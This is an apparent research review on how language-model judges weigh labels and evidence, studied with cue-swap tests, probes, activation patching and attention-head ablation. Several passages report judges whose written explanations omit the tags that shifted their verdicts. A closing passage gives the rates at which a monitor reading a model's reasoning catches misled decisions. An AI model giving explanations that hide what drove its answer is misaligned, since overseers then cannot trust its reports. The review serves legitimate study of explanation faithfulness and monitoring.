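The rule told the models to consider each source's record, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent and when events happened. It did not favor either answer. In the two larger models, restating the facts made the observers' records matter more, and adding the rule had an even bigger effect. Organizing the facts into a structured record barely changed this cue's influence. The smallest model still ignored the observers' records, but the rule raised its response to independence from 36 to 58 points.

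The irrelevant text alone reduced Qwen3.5-27B's text-order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points, and restating the facts reduced it further, to 6.6. Without the irrelevant text as a control, the whole reduction would have seemed to come from restating the facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the irrelevant text increased the text-order effect from 17 to 35 points.

For the audit, these results suggest copying the three findings next to the question and telling the model how much to trust ratings. Weller and Barkett's court study also found that when the prompt described the court's weights, most models' weights moved towards them. Neither result shows that the new weights would be right for audits.

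### Tags that judges rarely mention

To study acknowledgment, researchers need to ask models for reasons as well as answers. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added invented tags, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", and then ran the same pair with the tags swapped.

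*Verdict shift* is the change in how often a model chooses an answer when the tags are swapped. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it was tagged 2025 and the other answer was tagged 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42 per cent of the time, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. This is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

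The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the tag. It was zero for both models in every condition. The explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and added tags for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the results for the stories, which were typically 100–300 words long. Each cell gives the verdict shift in points, then the acknowledgment rate.

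| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI author | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 7, 0% | 19, 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31, 0% | 45, 1.5% | 35, 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5% | 25, 0% | 74, 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 25, 0% | 65, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 11, 0% | 46, 5.5% |

Across all tags and judges, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The average acknowledgment rate was 2 per cent for stories and 10 per cent for factual answers. Most acknowledgments came from two models. On factual answers, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the author's education in 58 per cent of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 76 per cent.

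Those two models also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 and 46 per cent of their explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping the ethnicity tags shifted their verdicts by 0 and −3 points. A model can therefore mention a cue that made no consistent difference to its verdicts. Gender tags had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them, as we would expect if the explanations were accurate.

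Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the tags as irrelevant. That seems right for the stories, but it is reasonable to doubt a scientific explanation dated 1950. A model could therefore be partly justified in judging factual answers differently because of their date, though it should still mention the date when it explains its judgment.

The format of the test may also have encouraged omissions. The prompt was to explain why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on its quality rather than a list of everything that affected the choice. A tag might change the model's assessment of a text's quality, in which case "clearer and more complete" would be an accurate but partial account. The required format also put the verdict before the reason, and because a model generates text in order, the written reason can't have contributed to the verdict.

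These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond to tags differently. For example, the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested avoided answers with fake citations, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored them.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can report what drives their decisions. An influential 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of these influences and construct their explanations afterwards. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much greater awareness. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports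 with weights fitted to the choices.

The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the home studies.

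To test whether people simply infer their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could, the researchers showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. These observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. The choosers seem to have known something about their weights that their choices did not show.

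Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-insight by assuming that everyone weighs and adds all attributes. In their own data, only 40 per cent of participants did so. However, participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. They were also expressing preferences, so the results may not carry over to experts who estimate an unknown fact from a long file.

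If people know their weights fairly well, showing them their fitted weights should teach them little. But Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) say this feedback is much more effective than telling people the outcome of each case. Karelaia and Hogarth, in a larger comparison, found no evidence that either kind of feedback improved judgments.

### How well models know theirs

Researchers can train a language model to weigh attributes in a chosen way, then test whether it reports those weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos and might prefer low ceilings. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the models' weights from new choices and, in separate conversations,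 asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without this training, correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want from a condo can't explain the result. Even for GPT-4o, though, the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variance in the fitted weights.

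Training the models to report some characters' weights accurately raised the correlations for other characters to about 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the model. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning a preference from examples might also teach a model to describe itself as having that preference.

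Freedman and Toni instead tested reports about single decisions, by asking models to choose between two short profiles and name the attribute that mattered most. The named attribute matched the one their regression identified 61 per cent of the time. The models named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

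Some of the mismatches occurred where the regression's top two attributes contributed almost equally. In those cases, the model named an attribute other than the regression's top one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where the top attribute was clearly ahead. Accuracy also varied by model and subject, from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software to 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini on public policy when it reasoned before answering.

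A mismatch can also come from the analyst's choice of measures. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the attributes people said they valued in AI responses with those they rewarded in their ratings. The two matched well when the researchers measured each attribute by how other participants perceived the AI models, and less well when they used proxies.

With audits, the coding errors described earlier could also make a model that relies mainly on the findings appear to rely more on the rating, so its accurate report of what it relied on would look false.

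### What an explanation of an audit is worth

Suppose a model predicts that the supplier will pass the inspection and explains that the lapses in gauge calibration are minor. The explanation shows that the model found the evidence about the gauges, but the prediction may not have depended on it. A model that followed the rating could have picked out a finding afterwards and described it to fit. Substitution is defined by how heavily the model weights the label and how its answers respond to edits, so no explanation can establish it or rule it out.

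Experimenters can still use a model's explanation to decide what to edit. If the explanation includes the auditing firm's reputation, which nobody coded as a cue, they can change the firm's name and see whether the prediction changes.

An experimenter can learn more from a model's explanations by comparing them across a label swap. A model might call the same nine overdue gauges "minor" when the rating is "Satisfactory" and "serious" when it is "Unsatisfactory". The label would then have changed how the model described the evidence, even if neither explanation mentioned the rating.

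The experimenter should also calculate the acknowledgment rate separately for the predictions that the label changed. Suppose swapping the rating changes 30 predictions out of 100. The rating appears in one model's explanations for 27 of those 30 predictions and 7 of the other 70, an overall rate of 34 per cent. It appears in another model's explanations for 14 of the 30 and 33 of the 70, an overall rate of 47 per cent. Only the first model's explanations are a good guide to where the rating mattered, because the second model's mention it about equally often whether or not it changed the prediction.

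Researchers can also ask a model for its weights directly. With only two cues, it is better to check the answer by comparing each cue's reported and fitted shares of the weight than by using a correlation, which can only be 1 or −1 when the weights differ. In the first archive, the rating has 88 per cent of the fitted weight. A model that reported a split of 60 to 40 in favour of the rating would get the order right but greatly understate its reliance on the rating.

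## Inside the model: evidence that is encoded but not used

A model can correctly report nine overdue gauges and still give them little weight in its prediction. Experiments on its answers can measure the gap between what it reports and what it uses, but they can't show where in the model the information loses its influence. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, because they can infer how a person uses cues only from that person's judgments. With an open-weight language model, whose parameters are public, researchers can record every internal state, replace some of them and run the model again.

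This lets them split the judge's side of the lens into two steps. *Encoding* turns the document into internal states, and *readout* turns those states into an answer. Laubrock pictures the steps as two lenses in series. A weak evidence effect could arise at either step. If a model never encodes the findings, a shorter document may help. If it encodes them but its answer doesn't depend on them, a clearer question or further training is more promising.

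### Probes and the answers behind the answer

To test encoding, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from the model's internal states. For the audits, they would record the state at the last position in a few hundred of them, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the findings are mild or serious, and test it on other audits. A probe that predicts well shows that the states contain the information in a form a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it.

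In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed that a yes-or-no answer is a poor baseline for a probe. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its internal states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a measure of how many words the premises and conclusion shared.

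Most of this information had reached the model's output. The model favored "yes" over "no" for every conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones (AUC 0.89). Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUC was less than 0.01 above that of the model's own probabilities. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with a model's answer probabilities before concluding that the model fails to use what it encodes.

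### Why a bias can't push sensitivity below chance

*Signal detection theory* separates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. The first is *sensitivity*, written d′. The second depends on a threshold, which the theory calls a criterion, though it has nothing to do with the criterion of the lens model. Laubrock calculated sensitivity from the AUC of each model's graded answers:

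d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5, the score expected from guessing, gives a d′ of 0. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1, and 0.24 gives −1.

Suppose a model gives log odds of failure of 1.5 to a supplier with mild findings and 0.5 to one with serious findings. It predicts failure for both, but a general tendency to answer "fail" can't explain why the supplier with mild findings scores higher. That tendency adds the same amount to both log odds, so removing it leaves the difference at one unit, and no choice of threshold can reverse the order. The AUC depends only on the order, so a uniform bias can't change it. If a model's sensitivity is reliably below zero, something that differs between mild and serious cases must be shifting its answers in the wrong direction.

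The argument holds only if the bias is the same for every document. Sainath's work on long inputs suggests that a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can vary with length and layout. If the audits with serious findings were also the longest, this variation alone could reverse the order. Experimenters can prevent this by comparing versions of equal length.

### Human or AI?

Laubrock studied six open-weight *base models*, trained only to continue text, and their *post-trained* versions, trained further to act as assistants. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. They judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages of 25 words each, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The segments and summaries were longer than the chats but fitted within 4,096 tokens, which is one model's context window and about six pages of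 the audit.

The table gives sensitivities. The answer columns are averages over the six models, all given the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes, median | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the answers were mostly near chance. The information was not hard to find, since a classifier using only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes and reached 1.73 on the chats.

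Post-training lowered sensitivity by an average of 0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.56. For a model that starts at chance, a fall of that size reduces the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50 to about 40 per cent. Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 pairings of a model with a type of text. With three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but sensitivity fell under every wording in only 8 of the 18 pairings.

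Some models tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a sensitivity of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it would get the order wrong in about three of every four pairs of one human text and one AI text.

A lens-model analysis of the chats, with 34 text properties as cues, suggests why. After post-training, the matching index G was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3. In their answers, these models treated formal features such as long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages contained more of both. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as stiff and formal, but the data don't allow a direct test of this.

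Laubrock also examined a cue that resembles a label: a sentence stating that 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer who trusted the sentence would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, when the stated share rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the ideal. Post-trained models gave more extreme log odds in general, which accounts for part of the increase. The shift also depended on the wording. In Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

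### Finding where the change sits

*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. It works without an adapter when both versions come from the same base model. Laubrock stitched together versions of Apertus, a Swiss open model, from before and after *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, the base version had a sensitivity of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned version reached 0.59, while the reverse combination fell to −0.50.

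The early layers therefore carried enough of the change to affect the answer even when combined with the other version's upper layers. But one hybrid was better than both originals and the other was worse, so stitching can produce effects that neither original has. Stitching also can't show where in the network the judgment goes wrong, because changes in the early layers may cause errors only through how later layers process their output.

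*Activation patching* is more selective. Researchers save the internal states from a run of one version of the model and insert some of them into a run of the other. At layer 16 of Apertus, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the text left the base model's sensitivity at 0.43. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the positions after the text, where the question was, lowered that sensitivity to −0.42. In the other direction, inserting the base model's states for the positions after the text raised the fine-tuned model's sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2, an open model from the US, showed the same pattern.

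Patching at one layer can mislead, so what looks like a pure change in readout here may not be one. By layer 16, the question positions have already taken in information from the text in lower layers, so replacing the text's states may come too late to matter. When Laubrock repeated the test at 12 layers, the text states accounted for roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the change at many layers in the lower half of Apertus. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it at any layer tested.

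### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock tested 748 pairs of true and false ones. In every base model, probes separated true from false perfectly, with a sensitivity of 4.54, the highest measurable for that number of pairs. But the sensitivity of the models' answers was only 0.80 for the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 for the Apertus base model. After supervised fine-tuning, it rose to 3.36 and 4.54, respectively.

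The base models may have checked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". A probe trained on statements without negation got the negated ones backwards in both models. This fits the explanation, but Laubrock did not test whether individual answers followed the same pattern. A model with this weakness might treat "no overdue gauges" in an audit much like "overdue gauges".

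The repair happened in different places in the two models. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the statement alone into the base model produced 82 per cent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded negation, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding. In Apertus, the statement's states produced at most 23 per cent of the improvement, while the states at positions after the statement produced 96 per cent by layer 10. A probe can score perfectly before and after training even if the encoding has changed.

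### What 2,000 examples can change

Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Post-training may therefore improve a judgment only when the data include valid examples of it. To test whether examples can set the direction of a readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments of news texts. The table gives the resulting sensitivities.

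| Texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news data | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though other AI systems had written these texts. But it made the model's judgments of chats worse than chance. Probes separated the chats about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model), so the training had mainly changed the readout.

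The model seems to have applied what it had learned from news texts to the chats. Laubrock trained a probe in the base model on news texts and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe's scores correlated 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier that used only the words of the news texts also classified the chats backwards, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves. This is shortcut learning as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

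The conversations alone, which were about 2 per cent of OLMo 2's real fine-tuning data, did not reproduce the original decline, so the experiment does not explain it.

Removing a shortcut may not be enough to make a model use the evidence. Laubrock also had the models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The base models tended to call positive reviews genuine and negative ones fake, and a review's sentiment explained 41 to 90 per cent of the variance in their judgments. Post-training largely removed this tendency in five of the six models. Their sensitivity still ranged only from 0.08 to 0.86, while probes reached at least 2.5.

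### Attention heads that follow shortcuts

Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which separately carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers can set a head's output to zero to switch it off and see how the answer changes.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify two-sentence excerpts from film reviews. They planted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, in about 0.3 per cent of the training data. That was enough to create a strong shortcut. Inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70 to 33 per cent, and inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews lowered it from 84 to 54 per cent.

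Patching traced much of the effect to a few heads in the later layers. At the last position, these heads drew on the actor's name and pushed the answer towards one label. The states at the name, like those at a front-page rating, can't draw on later words, so Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. "Before" refers here to the order of the text, since the heads act late in the network, when information from the rest of the review is also available.

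Switching off these heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 to 6 points and barely affected accuracy on reviews with their original names. But accuracy on negative reviews with the "positive" actor was still 11 points lower than on the originals.

Larger models have heads that respond to suggested answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B" and a false record of the model's earlier answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads produced when the cue was absent. This reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answers that the cues had changed, compared with at most 8 per cent for eight random heads. The same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

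The heads already existed in the base models. Training one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant dialogues without misleading cues made it follow such cues in a chat as often as a fully fine-tuned model did. Like Laubrock's results, this suggests that post-training can change how a model uses a cue without training examples that target it.

Weakening a label's influence lowers accuracy when the label is valid. Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its usual strength. This removed 75 per cent of the extra errors that wrong suggestions caused, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. This kind of intervention can't separate substitution from justified reliance.

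### Words that gain from being in the document

A label might also influence an answer simply because its words appear in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this *contextual entrainment*. Putting a sentence, or even one random word, before a question made the models more likely to repeat words from that text. The probability of such a word usually started out tiny but could rise 10 to 100 times. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones.

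For questions about capital cities, the researchers identified 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as responsible for entrainment. With a distracting sentence in the prompt, the distracting word ranked 38th on average among the model's possible next words. After they switched off the 36 heads, it ranked about 1,290th, compared with 1,757th without the distracting sentence. Switching off the heads reduced performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation by at most about 3 per cent. The correct answer ranked first on average with and without the distraction, so in this test entrainment changed the probabilities more than the answers.

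Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences also become more probable after they appear in the prompt. In the four model families they compared by size, the effect was weaker in larger models. All these prompts were very short, so it is unknown whether entrainment persists over 80 pages. Experimenters can reduce the risk by keeping the label's wording out of the answer options. For example, if the rating is "Satisfactory", they can ask for an expected number of faults instead of a choice between "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

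### When a label acts during reasoning

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) cut off models' written reasoning partway to compare planted answers with planted evidence. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either said that a particular wrong option was correct or made a false clinical claim supporting the same option. The table shows how often models chose that option.

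| Model | After a false clinical claim | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

In all three models, the bare assertion, a label, had more influence than the fabricated evidence. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

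To study timing, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of reasoning in which the DeepSeek model reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each piece at regular intervals, placed the part before the cut after the same question with the planted sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the partial reasoning.

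The model needed the first 35 per cent of the reasoning to choose the wrong answer at least half the time when false evidence was planted, and the first 72 per cent when a bare answer was planted. False evidence seems to shape the argument from early on, whereas a bare answer leaves little trace in it until near the end. However, the study did not compare these results with ordinary reasoning, where a model may also settle on an answer late. It also covered only 20 pieces of reasoning of each kind, all from one model.

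Zhang, Liu and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026). They counted reasoning as a shortcut if the model was right with a hint but wrong without it. On mathematics problems with the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is [answer]", models became confident earlier when they took the shortcut than when they solved the problem themselves.

The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence with the hint still in the prompt, while Linzmayer and Elhadad removed the planted sentence. A model could favor the suggested answer from the start and still write many paragraphs that would not lead another reader to it. An auditor could measure both by stopping the model after each paragraph and asking for its prediction, first with the rating in place and then with the rating deleted.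 The difference between the two predictions would show how much of the rating's influence is not yet in the written argument.

Early confidence is a warning sign of a shortcut, but not proof. In Qwen2.5-3B, it identified shortcuts with an AUC of 0.87 when training had taught the model to exploit question numbers that matched the answers. For the professor's hint, which is closer to a rating, the AUC was 0.78 in mathematics and only 0.64 in code. A model might also become confident early because an audit's findings are plainly serious. Comparing the same audit under both ratings would show whether the early confidence comes from the rating or the findings.

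### Tracing a rating and three findings

An experimenter could start with 200 long audits in the four versions of the crossed design, so that a probe for serious findings can't succeed by detecting the rating. The experimenter would train probes at the positions just after each finding and at the last position, where the model produces its answer, and compare the probes' predictions with the graded answers.

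| Probes after the findings | Probe at the last position | Order of the answers | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Near chance | The model does not encode the findings |
| Good | Poor | Near chance | The findings do not reach the point where the model answers |
| Good | Good | Near chance or reversed | The readout does not use the findings, or uses them wrongly |
| Good | Good | Good, but almost every answer is "pass" | The threshold is wrong |

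A poor probe result is less conclusive than a good one, because the model may encode the findings in a form that a simple classifier can't extract.

Patching could then trace the rating. The experimenter runs the "Satisfactory" version but inserts the states from the "Unsatisfactory" version at chosen positions. With L for the log odds of failure, the share of the label effect that the patch transfers is:

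Transferred share = (L_patched − L_satisfactory) / (L_unsatisfactory − L_satisfactory)

If the log odds are −1.0 with "Satisfactory", 1.0 with "Unsatisfactory" and 0.6 after the patch, the share is 0.8. The pages about gauges have the same words in both versions, so any effect from patching the states there would mean that the rating had changed how the model encoded the findings. If only patches at the question had an effect, the rating would be acting mainly on the readout. The two ratings need the same number of tokens so that every later position lines up.

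Probes could still misrepresent what the model encodes. If every serious version contains "nine of forty" and every mild one contains "one of forty", a probe can learn the wording of the edits. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by building valid and invalid conclusions from almost exactly the same words, and their probe still separated the two with an AUC of 0.90. A probe that averages the states over all 80 pages might also add up the three findings itself, even if the model never combines them.

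Storage and computing time are serious obstacles. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, saving every state for a 50,000-token audit takes about 13 gigabytes, or over 10 terabytes for 800 versions. Patching at 12 layers and five sets of positions in both directions requires 120 runs per pair of versions. One pair from each of 200 audits would therefore require 24,000 runs and 1.2 billion tokens. Laubrock limited the layer-by-layer tests of negated statements to 100 pairs because of computing time, even though each statement was a single sentence. Saving only the states at the rating, the findings and the question would reduce the storage but not the number of runs. Some of the best-documented open models can't be used at all, since an 80-page audit is about twelve times too long for OLMo 2.

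The companies behind leading commercial models do not release the models' internal states or full written reasoning. Without the reasoning, misled decisions are harder to detect. In the medical study, a monitor that read an open model's reasoning caught 78 per cent of the misled decisions, with false alarms on 5 per cent of the others. Monitors given only the final response caught at most 32 per cent.

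Researchers can still separate sensitivity from the threshold in a closed model by asking for confidence ratings. Laubrock did this with four commercial models on the German chats, and none of the models labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages well, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, so its main problem was the threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5, which no threshold could fix. Confidence ratings can't show whether GPT-5.4-mini encoded the difference between AI and human messages correctly and then used it wrongly.
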